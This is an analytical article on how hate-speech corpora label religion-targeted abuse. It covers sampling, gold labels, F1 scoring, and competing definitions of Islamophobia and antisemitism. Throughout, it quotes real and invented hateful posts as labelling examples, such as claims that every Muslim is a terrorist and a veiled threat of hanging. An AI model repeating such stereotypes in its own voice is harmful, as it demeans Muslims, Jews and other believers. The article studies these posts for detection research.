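# Annotator disagreement over religious abuse in hate-speech corpora

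## How hate-speech corpora are made and why religion is hard to label

A hate-speech corpus is a collection of posts, usually from social media, that people have each labelled as hateful or not. Researchers and platforms use these corpora to train and test automatic detectors. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines hate speech as speech that attacks a group or one of its members, or promotes hate towards them, because of an identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Religion-targeted abuse is abusive content aimed at people because of their religion. Corpus builders follow no standard method, and *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), which surveyed 135 corpora in 36 languages, found large differences at almost every step of construction.

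Annotators, who assign the labels, often disagree. Posts about a religion are especially hard to label because the same words can be an attack on believers, a criticism of what they believe, or a joke about either. Anyone who builds or uses such a corpus therefore has to consider why annotators disagree, how to handle the disputes, and how far to trust the resulting labels.

### From a post to a gold label

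Annotators disagreed over a debate.org post reproduced in *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation* (Holtermann, Lauscher and Ponzetto, 2022). The user wrote "I have no issue with Islam, or any religion in general", but then told an opponent that "y'all act as if terrorism is 100% okay" and that this had to change before Muslims could consider Islam "anywhere close to a great religion". The post can be read as accusing Muslims of condoning terrorism while sparing their religion, or as judging Islam itself. The annotators were labelling stereotypical bias, under the heading of Islamophobia, rather than hate speech as such, but the annotation steps are the same for both.

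Hateful posts are rare in most places, so a random sample would contain few of them, and 73 of the corpora in the survey by Wang and colleagues rely on keyword searches instead. Holtermann and colleagues paired words for Muslims and Islam with stereotyped words such as "terrorist" and "bomb", and kept passages where both words in a pair appeared close together. That is presumably how the debate post got in. The same search also finds passages by people who reject the stereotype, so a corpus of this kind contains a lot of borderline material. In *Addressing religious hate online*, Ramponi, Testa and colleagues (2022) searched Twitter only for neutral words such as "Islam", "Torah" and "Catholicism", because offensive search terms skew a corpus towards explicit abuse. The choice of search terms affects prevalence, the share of posts that end up with a given label. Ramponi and colleagues' English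 tweets were labelled religious hate in 663 of 7,028 cases (9.4%), while 35% of Holtermann and colleagues' Islamophobia sentences were labelled biased.

Annotators then work from written guidelines, which consist of a definition, rules and examples. Wang and colleagues found that 23 of the 135 corpora report no definition, 71 borrow one and 41 supply their own. The wording matters because published definitions differ on whether contempt for a religion counts as hate speech when the writer shows none for its followers. Holtermann and colleagues tested their guidelines on 90 arguments and revised them after feedback from the annotators. This is common practice, but it evidently did not settle every case.

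Their four annotators each labelled a separate quarter of the corpus, and all four labelled a further 50 arguments. Disagreement can only show up where several people have labelled the same text, so if a post like this one had been in one of the quarters, it would have received one person's label and no sign of doubt. Other teams use more overlap. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers of Persian each label all 10,000 tweets. Researchers then report inter-annotator agreement, usually as a kappa or alpha score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

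Finally, the corpus makers combine each post's labels into a single gold label, which the corpus releases as correct. Of the surveyed corpora, 48 use a simple majority, 27 bring in extra annotators from outside the original pool, and eight settle disputes in team meetings; the last two methods are forms of adjudication. Nine corpora discard the disputed posts. Holtermann and colleagues took a majority vote on the shared arguments, but four voters can split two against two, and then somebody has to choose a tie-break. Depending on the procedure, the same annotations could leave the debate post labelled biased, labelled unbiased or discarded.

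Most corpora release labels that don't show whether annotators disagreed. *MISO-BR* (2026), a corpus of misogyny in Brazilian Portuguese, marks every gold label as unanimous or decided by majority, which other corpora could easily do too. Its three annotators disagreed on 129 of 816 items (15.8%).

### What a benchmark score measures

Corpus makers usually hold back some labelled posts from training and score detectors on them. A benchmark is a labelled test set that people use to compare detectors, and the scores are calculated from simple counts.

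Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful by the gold labels. A detector flags 120 posts, and 60 of those flags match the gold label. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 60/120 = 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector finds, 60/100 = 0.60. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.60}{0.50 + 0.60} \approx 0.55$$

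The detector's accuracy, the share of all posts it labels correctly, is 90% here (60 hateful posts and 840 harmless ones out of 1,000). A program that never flags anything also reaches 90%, so many papers report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes. The detector's macro-F1 is 0.74, compared with 0.47 for the program that flags nothing.

This happened with the English tweets of Ramponi and colleagues. Always answering "not religious hate" yields an accuracy of 90.57 and a macro-F1 of 47.52, both out of 100. Their best detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, has a lower accuracy, 81.46, but a higher macro-F1, 64.94.

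A model's precision and recall can also differ widely. Bokaei and colleagues asked models to name the target of each hateful tweet. When the target was religion, GPT-5 found most of the cases (recall 81.2), but only about one in seven of its "religion" answers matched the gold label (precision 14.5). A LLaMA-3 model fine-tuned on the corpus used the label far less often, with a precision of 65.1 and a recall of 32.7.

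All of these numbers are calculated as if the gold labels were correct. If ten of the detector's 60 correct flags in the invented test set were posts like the one from debate.org, the vote on them could have gone the other way. Reversing those ten labels would lower the F1 from 0.55 to 0.48, with no change in the detector's output.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whether a split vote is a problem depends on what the corpus is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines fix one definition and annotators apply it regardless of their own views. A platform that wants a detector to enforce its content policy needs labels of this kind. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement, and the corpus works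 like a detailed opinion survey.

Under a prescriptive scheme, the guidelines in principle determine the right label for every post. If two annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines didn't cover the case, and either problem needs fixing. For the debate post, the fix would probably be a new rule about remarks that exempt Islam and blame Muslims, followed by a second round of labelling.

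A descriptive scheme sets no correct answer, so a split among annotators is itself a finding that readers interpret the post differently. A majority vote would delete that information. Wang and colleagues also conclude that a single gold label suits a prescriptive corpus but defeats the purpose of a descriptive one. However, researchers using the descriptive approach cannot tell from the labels alone whether a dissenting vote was an opinion or a mistake, and three or four annotators are too few to represent any population well.

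Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment to show how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 crowd workers in Britain into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets.

| Question put to the group | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
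| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Earlier annotators had split two to one on all of these tweets, so the low kappas exaggerate how much people would disagree on an ordinary sample, but the comparison between groups is still valid. The bottom row is the most useful part of that comparison. A short definition and an appeal to objective criteria did not improve agreement, and people apparently fell back on their own views. The 0.78 is good evidence that people can follow a detailed rule, but no agreement score can establish whether the rule draws the line in the right place.

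Many corpora have been vague about whether their labels should represent a range of opinion (the descriptive approach) or apply one standard consistently (the prescriptive approach). Röttger and colleagues looked at 11 English corpora and could not assign two widely used early ones to either approach. They worry that such data does neither. Some newer projects are more explicit. Bokaei and colleagues call their Persian corpus prescriptive, treat agreement as a quality target and discuss the cases that a majority vote doesn't settle. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) turns a platform's own policy into a coding scheme and has three native speakers label each tweet.

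### Why religion is harder than many other targets

Religion sometimes draws higher agreement than other categories. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) places religion among the less consistent categories, yet its scores for religion run from 0.59 to 0.75 and are higher than those for gender in every comparison. In Holtermann and colleagues' study, annotators agreed more on Islamophobia (a kappa of 0.72 for whole arguments) than on queerphobia (0.61).

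*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports more disagreement over posts that name a social group than over posts that do not (0.30 against 0.13 on its measure), but among hateful posts, annotators disagreed less when a group was named. An open slur against Muslims or Jews is probably about as easy to label as any other slur. The hard posts are those that mix religion with one of the many other subjects it overlaps with.

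A religion is both an identity and a set of beliefs, and beliefs are open to criticism. In one tweet from the corpus of Ramponi and colleagues, a user writes that "we had the bible and christ before muhammed and the quran" and asks whether the latter two are superfluous. The tweet does not mention Muslims, and a Christian apologist might say the same in a public debate. But the annotation guidelines count claims that one religion is superior to another as a mild form of hate, and they include this tweet as an example. An annotator who thinks it is legitimate to criticize doctrine would disagree. Holtermann and colleagues found that most of their disputes over Islamophobia concerned arguments that separate Islam from Muslims. In their queerphobia data, annotators similarly split over posts condemning homosexual conduct but not homosexual people. The difficulty is therefore not unique to religion,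 but it comes up constantly there because religions make claims about what is true and how people should live.

Religion also overlaps with ethnicity, nationality and migration. Another tweet in the same corpus warns countries against accepting Muslims and adds, "those people they're not refugees, they're all terrorist". The target could be a faith or a group of migrants. In Ramponi and colleagues' study, the Italian annotators could tick more than one category of target group, and did so for 57 tweets. The published counts imply that all 57 combined religious hate with another category, and that in 44 of them the other category was racism, which here includes nationality and ethnicity. The English annotators had to choose a single main category, so their labels don't record any overlap of this kind.

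A corpus about one religion has a related problem, because hostile tweets about other groups count as negative examples. Vidgen and Yasseri (2018), in *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media*, looked through 300 tweets from far-right accounts and found that many of those without an Islamophobic label expressed hatred of other groups, such as immigrants. The labels are correct by the definition in use, but a detector trained on such data has to learn to label very similar hostile tweets differently.

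Finally, religions have clergy, parties and sometimes whole states, which are legitimate targets of political criticism. Guidelines often try to separate attacks on them from religious hate. Ramponi and colleagues put abuse of governments, parties and institutions under a separate label, and *AHA-Memes* (2026), a corpus of Arabic memes, does not count attacks on terrorist organisations as hate speech. The distinction is harder to make where clerics govern. In the Persian tweets of Bokaei and colleagues, 76% of the hate is political and only 6% religious, and "mullah" can appear in either kind. One tweet asks "what colour rope do you prefer, you British-bred mullahs?", a veiled threat of hanging, and its gold label lists both politics and religion as targets. A second tweet, which sarcastically contrasts a mullah with "the people", who "are human", is labelled as targeting only religion. The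 three annotators agreed less on who the target was (a kappa of 0.60) than on whether a tweet was hateful (0.69).

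## Deciding whether the target is a religion or its believers

A post can insult a religion without mentioning its followers, and corpus builders have to decide whether that counts as religion-targeted abuse. Some count only abuse of believers. Others also count sweeping hostility towards the religion, and a few label criticism of the religion separately. Researchers have published corpora of all these kinds under the heading of Islamophobia, so users can't tell from the heading alone which rule the annotators applied.

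### How published corpora define Islamophobia

Vidgen and Yasseri, adapting a definition by the political scientist Erik Bleich, count a post as Islamophobic if it expresses "indiscriminate negativity against Islam or Muslims". The word "indiscriminate" is important because it distinguishes writing off the entire religion from objecting to one teaching.

Their annotators then sorted tweets into strong, weak and non-Islamophobic. Strong Islamophobia is explicit negativity against all Muslims, such as calling them barbarians. Weak Islamophobia is either milder negativity against all Muslims, such as a remark about how "different" they are, or explicit negativity against some of them. Neither definition mentions Islam itself, so a tweet reading only "Islam is evil" would meet the general definition of Islamophobia but fit neither the strong nor the weak class. The annotators agreed closely (a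 Fleiss' kappa of 0.84), so they presumably shared an understanding of such tweets, perhaps from the two pilot rounds in which the team developed the guidelines, but another team working from the published definitions would have to guess how to label them.

In *Enhancing Automated Hate Speech Detection*, Aldreabi and Blackburn (2023) had annotators label 2,000 Reddit comments about Islam under both Vidgen and Yasseri's definition of Islamophobia and the same definition with the words "Islam or" removed, so that it covered only Muslims. Annotators labeled 1,022 comments Islamophobic under the broad definition and 520 under the Muslims-only one, so about half of the positive labels depended on the definition. This difference could not be detected from the agreement scores, because Cohen's kappa was above 0.9 under both definitions.

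The gap is probably larger than the two definitions alone would produce. Aldreabi and Blackburn's criteria for applying the broad definition included criticizing the history or teachings of Islam and defaming religious figures. These criteria are much broader than "indiscriminate negativity", since a person can criticize one teaching and respect the rest. A team that took "indiscriminate" literally would have arrived at a figure between 520 and 1,022.

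They also trained a detector on each set of labels and ran both on 200,000 comments. The detector trained on the broad labels flagged 51,492 comments, and the Muslims-only detector flagged 49,383, only 4% fewer. Four forums account for 1,958 of the net difference of 2,109 comments.

| Reddit forum | Flags, Islam or Muslims | Flags, Muslims only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| exmuslim | 4,284 | 2,997 | −30% |
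| atheism | 623 | 390 | −37% |
| askgaybros | 431 | 277 | −36% |
| DebateReligion | 373 | 89 | −76% |

The overall totals are hard to interpret because the researchers discarded some harmless comments before training the Muslims-only detector. Islamophobic comments made up 42% of its training data but only 26% of the labelled sample, which may have made it flag too many comments. The pattern across forums is more informative, and it shows that the broad definition most affects forums where people argue about religion or talk about leaving it. But the exmuslim forum still has the most flags under either definition, and we can't tell from the counts whether those 2,997 comments attack Muslims or are false alarms.

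The same research group later tried a separate label for criticism. Aldreabi, Chhangani and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Inclusivity*, relabelled existing Twitter and Reddit data with three classes:

- **General discourse about Islam and Muslims** is neutral or friendly, such as Ramadan greetings or a discussion of religious practice.
- **Criticism of Islamic teachings and figures** may be offensive in tone, as long as it concerns doctrine or historical figures and not Muslims as a community. One example is a writer whose faith is shaken by "the disturbing homophobic verses in the Quran".
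- **Comments against Muslims** stereotype or demean them, or call for violence or discrimination. One example is "Every Muslim is a potential terrorist."

| Source | General discourse | Criticism of teachings and figures | Comments against Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (4,477 posts) | 2,401 | 197 | 1,879 |
| Reddit (2,000 posts) | 979 | 659 | 362 |

On Reddit, criticism of Islam is nearly twice as common as comments against Muslims, so annotators with only two labels have to force a third of the posts into one of them. On Twitter, they have to do this for only about 4% of posts. The definition therefore matters more for a Reddit corpus than for a Twitter one.

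A separate class for criticism also leaves the definition to users, who can merge the class with the comments against Muslims for a broad definition or with general discourse for a narrow one. The drawback is that annotators now have two boundaries to judge. In another published example of criticism, the writer claims that people who leave Islam keep quiet because "they would be murdered for it". This is both a claim about Islamic doctrine and an accusation about what Muslims would do, so a reasonable annotator could put it in either class.

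The group seems to have moved the boundary within its own work. The Reddit posts labelled as criticism or as comments against Muslims add up to 1,021, one fewer than the broad count of Aldreabi and Blackburn, so the two papers probably used the same comments. If so, the number of comments counted as anti-Muslim fell from 520 to 362, although the aim in both papers was to protect Muslims and leave criticism of Islam alone.

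*Beyond Binary* (Aldreabi, Harahsheh and colleagues, 2024) presents a third scheme from the group, which departs from that principle. Its harmless category includes religious debate only if it is respectful, and its class for severe Islamophobia includes derogatory or offensive comments aimed at "Muslims or Islam". An abusive post about the Quran would count as hate speech in this scheme but as criticism in *Toward Inclusivity*. But the claim that all Muslims are terrorists is only "implicit or mild" Islamophobia here. Three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 on Twitter but 0.74 on Reddit, and the paper attributes the lower figure partly to religious debates, where annotators disagreed over what was critique and what was offence.

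### The case for separating belief from believer

The main argument for separating a religion from its believers is freedom of expression. In most democracies people may reject a religion's teachings, even rudely. Aldreabi and Blackburn appeal to the First Amendment of the US Constitution when they exclude criticism of Islamic teachings from their definition. Humanists UK (2026), which campaigns for non-religious people, welcomed the British government's new definition of anti-Muslim hostility on similar grounds, saying that it restricts speech that harms people and protects speech critical of Islam.

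Ex-Muslims, atheists, feminists and gay people often have personal reasons to be angry with a religion, and their posts may contain the same harsh words as a bigot's. If a broad definition leads annotators to label those posts as hate, a detector trained on the labels will tend to remove posts by dissenters, some of whom are themselves at risk. The forum counts above are decent evidence that this would happen, though they come from a detector's output and nobody checked each flag by hand.

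Others reply that attacks on a religion often stand in for attacks on its followers. A 1997 report by the Runnymede Trust, a British race-equality think tank, defined Islamophobia as "unfounded hostility towards Islam", together with the discrimination and exclusion that Muslims suffer as a result. In *Islamophobia and anti-Muslim hatred*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism, Amanullah (2023) says that people may legitimately argue that Islam is uniquely supportive of violence, but that some use the same claim to justify treating Muslims as a security threat.

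Many attackers are evidently not interested in doctrine. Amanullah cites London police figures for 2016 in which 7% of the victims of Islamophobic hate crimes were not Muslims and the faith of another 19% was unknown. Such figures support the definition proposed in 2018 by a cross-party group of British parliamentarians, who defined Islamophobia as "a type of racism that targets expressions of Muslimness or perceived Muslimness". Under this definition, an annotator judges whether a post treats people as foreign or inferior because they seem Muslim, rather than what it says about Islam. This still leaves a lot of room for judgement, because the Quran, a headscarf and a mosque could all be expressions of Muslimness.

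The reply is correct about how some speech works, but it doesn't follow that annotators should label every attack on Islam as hate. Few of the reply's supporters seem to want that. ISD's definition excludes criticism of Islam unless someone uses it deliberately to provoke hatred of Muslims where they are a vulnerable minority. The sociologist Nasar Meer thinks the British government's definition is too narrow but approves, in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, of its statement that protecting Muslims does not mean shielding Islam from criticism.

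The underlying dispute is over whether anyone can tell when "Islam" means "Muslims". ISD's exception depends on the writer's purpose and on the country, and an annotator looking at a single tweet usually knows neither. Sometimes the wording makes the target clear. "Islam should go back where it came from", for example, is hard to read as a remark about theology. For most posts, though, annotators would need a specific rule or more context than the corpus provides.

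### The disputed arguments about Islam and Muslims

In the debate.org post about terrorism that split Holtermann and colleagues' annotators, the writer exempts the religion and blames its followers. Most definitions address the reverse case, in which someone attacks Islam but claims to have nothing against Muslims. A Muslims-only definition should cover the post, and so should the broader one, provided that "y'all act as if terrorism is 100% okay" refers to Muslims in general. It might refer only to the opponent and a few like-minded people. Annotators had to decide whom the writer meant and how much weight to give the opening disclaimer, and choosing between religion and believers as the protected target would not have settled either question.

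The keyword search behind the corpus probably made such cases more common, because it put words for Muslims and words for Islam in a single list and left the annotators to separate the two. The paper's examples include a sentence labelled biased, which says that Muslims "are following the religion of violence, hate and terror". It condemns both the followers and the faith, so annotators did not have to decide which was the target. Another example, which says that "there should be punishments for terrorism, but not for Islam itself", is labelled unbiased.

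Annotators also split over condemnations of homosexual conduct in the queerphobia half of the corpus. Holtermann and colleagues concluded that some annotators treated being gay and living in a gay relationship as the same thing, while others distinguished them. Annotators may disagree about religion for a similar reason. Some may see a faith as an opinion that a person holds and could give up, while others see it as part of who someone is and so count contempt for the faith as contempt for the person. Guidelines can specify which view to apply, but they have to do so explicitly.

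### Antisemitism and speech about Israel

The two best-known definitions of antisemitism are about hostility to Jews, and neither gives an example involving criticism of Judaism as a doctrine. A corpus builder who covers several religions by copying a standard definition for each could therefore end up protecting Islam as a religion but not Judaism. The main dispute over antisemitism concerns speech about the state of Israel.

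The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted its working definition of antisemitism in 2016. The definition begins with "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews" (IHRA, 2016). This wording is too vague for labelling posts, so in practice annotators rely on the 11 examples that follow it. Günther Jikeli and colleagues, for instance, have used the definition to label tweets.

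*The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021), initially signed by 210 scholars, responds directly to the IHRA definition. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews", extends this to Jewish institutions, and gives 15 guidelines. Its signatories object that the IHRA text is unclear and that seven of its 11 examples focus on Israel. Both documents count Holocaust denial and the myth that Jews secretly control governments or the media as antisemitic. Most of their differences concern Israel, so the choice between them changes little for traditional antisemitic abuse.

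| Statement or action | IHRA | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Applying traditional antisemitic images to Israel | Example of antisemitism | Antisemitic on the face of it |
| Blaming Jews in general for what Israel does | Example of antisemitism | Antisemitic on the face of it |
| Calling the existence of a State of Israel a racist endeavour | Example of antisemitism | Opposing Zionism is not antisemitic on the face of it, but denying Jews in Israel the right to exist and flourish as Jews is |
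| Judging Israel by a standard not applied to other democracies | Example of antisemitism | Not antisemitic in itself |
| Comparing Israeli policy with that of the Nazis | Example of antisemitism | Not mentioned; comparison with other historical cases is not antisemitic in itself |
| Boycotting Israel | Not mentioned | Not antisemitic in itself |

Both lists require annotators to consider context. The IHRA definition says that its examples "could, taking into account the overall context," be antisemitic, and that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not. An annotator who flags every Nazi comparison is therefore applying a stricter rule than the IHRA's. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, readers should consider the speaker's intention, past statements and identity, because hostility to Israel might come from hatred of Jews or from a Palestinian's own experience of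 the state. Most corpora don't give annotators this information about the speaker.

Defenders of the IHRA definition point to its acceptance among Jews and among institutions. The European Commission's *Definition of antisemitism* cites a survey in which, by its account, the vast majority of Jewish Europeans saw the definition's examples as antisemitic. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, which promotes the definition, counts 1,334 adoptions by governments and other bodies up to the end of 2025 in *Global support for IHRA antisemitism definition grew in 2025, surpassing 1,300 adoptions* (2026). The survey is useful evidence of how the people concerned hear such statements. The number of adoptions is not much help to a corpus builder, because a city council can endorse the definition without using it to label posts.

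Critics argue that institutions use the definition to suppress political speech. One of them, Kenneth Stern, was a lead drafter of the 2004 text that IHRA built on. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Bad Deal*, he objects to its use against speech about Israel on university campuses. Dave Rich of the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews, disputes how often this happens. Rich (2021) quotes the Palestine Solidarity Campaign admitting that it knew of no British university that had directly cited the definition to shut down a legitimate event.

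The *NJN Brief* (2026) from New Jewish Narrative, an American group critical of the IHRA definition, describes the definition as a tool made for researchers and opposes its use outside academic research. On that view, labelling posts to study antisemitism would be acceptable, but a platform that trained a detector on the same labels and removed what it flagged would be using the definition to police speech. Once a corpus is published, its builder can't control whether the labels are used for research or moderation.

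The Jerusalem Declaration has critics on both sides. The Antisemitism Policy Trust's *Redefining antisemitism* (2026) criticises it for not calling comparisons between Israel and Nazi Germany antisemitic, and for not mentioning the blood libel (the myth that Jews murder Christians for their blood) or the charge that Jews killed Jesus. An annotator could still catch the blood libel under the guideline about linking Jews with evil, but would have to know the myth and make the connection, so the omission matters more for a labelling team than for a scholar. Arria's *New antisemitism definition excludes BDS but Palestine activists say it’s still flawed* reports that Palestinian activists welcomed the challenge to IHRA but criticised the Declaration's framing.

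The Declaration has a clear advantage for labelling because it also lists what is not antisemitic. Annotators need negative examples as much as positive ones, and IHRA has only a general sentence about criticism of Israel. Corpus builders can also combine the two texts, since the Declaration's preamble says that institutions that have adopted IHRA can use the Declaration to interpret it. A team could also record which example or guideline a post falls under, so that users who reject the rule on Nazi comparisons can remove those labels and keep the rest.

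### What labels borrow from law and platform rules

Corpus builders often take the line between belief and believer from law or from a platform's policy, which draw it for a different purpose. In England and Wales, the Public Order Act 1986 makes it a crime to use threatening words or behaviour with the intention of stirring up religious hatred, meaning hatred of a group of people defined by their religion or lack of one. Section 29J protects criticism, ridicule, insult and even abuse of religions and of their followers' beliefs and practices, as well as attempts to persuade people to abandon their faith. The Act separates belief from believer sharply, but a corpus that used the full offence as its definition of hate speech would contain very few positives, because most hateful posts are not threats.

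The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts drew up under the UN human rights office in 2012, sets a similarly high threshold for criminal incitement. It lists six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. An annotator with an isolated post can assess its content and form, but the other five factors mostly require information that a typical corpus leaves out. A label of "incitement" from such a corpus should therefore not be read as a legal finding.

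European human rights law does not always separate a belief from its believers. Austrian courts fined a woman €480 for disparaging religious doctrines after she suggested at public seminars that Muhammad had paedophilic tendencies. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of her freedom of expression, and accepted that Austria could weigh that freedom against other people's religious feelings and the preservation of religious peace. Under the three classes of Aldreabi and colleagues, her remarks would probably count as criticism of a religious figure.

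Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, revised in January 2025, prohibits direct attacks on people because of characteristics that include religious affiliation, but generally permits attacks on concepts and institutions. It makes an exception for attacks on beliefs or practices when those attacks are likely to contribute to imminent harm, intimidation or discrimination against the people associated with them. This exception is a limited version of the argument that a religion can stand in for its followers. Moderators may have background information that helps them apply the exception, but annotators who copy the policy into their guidelines usually don't.

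### The British definition in late 2026

The newest official attempt to distinguish attacks on Islam from attacks on Muslims is the UK Government's *A Definition of Anti-Muslim Hostility*, published on 9 March 2026. It applies to England and is non-statutory, so it doesn't change the law. It covers criminal acts directed at Muslims or people taken for Muslims, prejudicial stereotyping of them, and unlawful discrimination, all of which must be intentional. Stereotyping, the part most relevant to social media, counts only if the writer treats Muslims as a group with fixed negative characteristics "with the intention of encouraging hatred against them". The definition explicitly protects the right to ridicule or insult Islam.

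Some Muslim organisations and academics think this definition leaves out too much. Javed (2026) reports in *'Anti-Muslim hostility' definition falls short, say senior Muslim figures* that the Islamophobia Response Unit, which supports victims, will not adopt it because it focuses on intent and hostility instead of racism. Meer adds that "hostility" suggests isolated incidents and misses routine suspicion and discrimination. Requiring intent causes a more basic problem for annotation, because a person can repeat a stereotype out of ignorance or to get a laugh, and the post may look exactly like one written with hostile intent.

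Six months after publication, few of the public bodies that might be expected to use the definition had adopted it. Jeraj (2026), in *No anti-Muslim hostility tsar six months after government pledge*, asked the ten councils and ten health service trusts with the highest proportions of Muslims in their areas, and found that one council and three trusts had done so. The government had still not appointed the special representative it had promised to oversee the definition's use. Government insiders blamed concerns about the structure around the role, and then the change of prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham. In the same month Sohaib (2026), in *Is the UK Government Waiting for Someone to Be Killed*, complained on behalf of the Muslim Council of Britain that practical guidance was also missing.

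Shehadi (2026) reported in *UK leader Burnham promises to fight anti-Muslim hatred after 'decade of division'* that Burnham promised at the end of October to appoint an adviser to fight anti-Muslim hatred. On 22 November, Zeteo's *Hate In the UK* (2026) reported that the government still did not accept the parliamentary group's definition of Islamophobia as a type of racism. Corpus builders can use the March text, but without official guidance they will have to write their own rules for inferring intent.

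### Four posts under three definitions

Suppose three teams label the same four invented posts. One uses the general definition from Vidgen and Yasseri, another uses the three classes from Aldreabi and colleagues, and the third uses the British government's text. Every annotator applies their team's definition correctly.

| Invented post | Vidgen and Yasseri | Aldreabi and colleagues | UK Government |
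|---|---|---|---|
| "Islam is a poisonous religion and always has been." | Islamophobic | Criticism of teachings and figures | Not hostility |
| "I left Islam because its rule on apostates is cruel." | Not Islamophobic | Criticism of teachings and figures | Not hostility |
| "Muslims are liars, every one of them." | Islamophobic | Comment against Muslims | Hostility only if meant to encourage hatred |
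| "Smash the windows of every Muslim shop in town tonight." | Islamophobic | Comment against Muslims | Hostility |

All three definitions classify the call to smash windows as abusive and the ex-Muslim's remark as not abusive. The first team labels the attack on Islam Islamophobic because it condemns the whole religion, while the other two teams treat it as criticism or protected insult. Both research teams count the post about liars as abusive, but the British government's definition requires an intention that isn't clear from the post. If the third team decides that it can't infer one, three of the four posts are abusive under the broadest definition, two under the three-class scheme and one under the government's. The annotators within each team could agree perfectly even though these counts differ.

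Aldreabi and Blackburn used the same general definition as Vidgen and Yasseri, but their criteria counted criticism of Islamic teachings as Islamophobia, so a team following those criteria would label even the ex-Muslim's post Islamophobic. The criteria given to annotators can matter as much as the published definition.

The choice of labels also changes a detector's score. A detector that flags exactly the three posts that are Islamophobic under Vidgen and Yasseri's definition has an F1 of 1.0 on their labels. Its F1 falls to 0.80 on the three-class labels, if only comments against Muslims count as positive, and to 0.50 on the government's labels. A user could later convert the three-class labels to fit a broad or a narrow definition, but would have to separate criticism of a single teaching from wholesale condemnation. The government's labels could not be derived from either of the other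 sets, because neither team recorded what the writer intended.

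## Writing rules for criticism, satire and quoted abuse

A team that has fixed its definition will still meet posts that the definition doesn't settle. If the definition covers both abuse of believers and wholesale hostility to their religion, annotators must still decide whether a harsh argument about scripture is hostile, whether a joke about priests is a joke about Catholics, and whether a user who repeats a slur to complain about it has written something abusive. Guidelines cover such posts with more specific rules, and a large share of the labels in a corpus can depend on how those rules are worded.

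### A five-level scheme for Christianity, Islam and Judaism

Ramponi and colleagues published a detailed scheme that applies the same rules to three religions. Their definition of religious hate, adapted from Vidgen and Yasseri, covers indiscriminate negativity towards a religion or its followers. Annotators apply the definition by answering up to five questions in order.

| Level | Question | Labels |
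|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the tweet abusive? | abusive, not abusive |
| 2 | Who or what is the target? | a protected group or one of its members as such, an individual, another entity, no target |
| 3 | What kind of group is it? | religious hate, racism, misogyny, other |
| 4 | Which religion? | anti-Christianity, anti-Islam, anti-Judaism |
| 5 | What form does the hatred take? | animosity, derogation and dehumanization, threatening language, abusive humor |

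Annotators apply the last two levels only to tweets they have judged to be abusive and aimed at a group of people. They stop at level 2 for abuse of a government, a party or an institution. That level has no label for a doctrine or a holy book, even though the definition includes hostility to a religion. An annotator who reads an attack on the Quran therefore has to treat it as an attack on Muslims, group it with abuse of governments and parties, or decide that it isn't abusive.

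At level 5, "derogation and dehumanization" covers explicit insults and descriptions of believers as animals. "Threatening language" covers wishing harm on a religious group, justifying it or encouraging it. Harm includes social exclusion, so an Italian tweet saying that all Muslims, good or bad, should be sent home counts as a threat. "Animosity" covers hatred that the writer only implies, and "abusive humor" covers jokes.

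The team began with some labels for particular religions and replaced them with general ones during pilot rounds on the Italian tweets. One of the original labels, "diminishing", covered Holocaust denial and comparisons between Covid-19 measures and the Holocaust. Both are now labelled "animosity", except for denial in which the writer also insults or demonizes Jews. General labels make it possible to compare religions, but researchers can no longer use a label to find Holocaust denial.

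| Form of religious hate | Italian labels | English labels |
|---|---|---|
| Animosity | 381 (68%) | 400 (55%) |
| Derogation and dehumanization | 141 (25%) | 249 (34%) |
| Threatening language | 18 (3%) | 28 (4%) |
| Abusive humor | 17 (3%) | 50 (7%) |

The English column counts 64 of the 663 tweets twice, because two forms tied for the most votes. In both languages, more than half of the labels are animosity, the mildest form and the hardest to define, so the rules for animosity determine much of what counts as religious hate in the corpus.

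### When criticism counts as animosity

The guidelines list nine kinds of statement that count as animosity. Most are insinuations, such as blaming a person's bad behaviour on their religion, using "They're Muslims" as an insult, or complaining that a group gets special treatment. Two can also apply to religious argument. One is a claim that a religion is superior "at the expense of others", and the other is "ill-founded criticisms" of the followers of another religion or of a subgroup within the same one.

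The published English example of animosity is the tweet that calls Muhammad and the Quran "rather superfluous" after Christ and the Bible. To apply that label, an annotator has to find the tweet abusive and then decide that it targets Muslims. An annotator could defend this because "superfluous" is belittling, the question is rhetorical, and the tweet is a reply to another user, who may well have been a Muslim. But the writer also gives a reason that a reader can argue with, roughly that the earlier revelation was enough, and a Jew could ask the same question about the New Testament.

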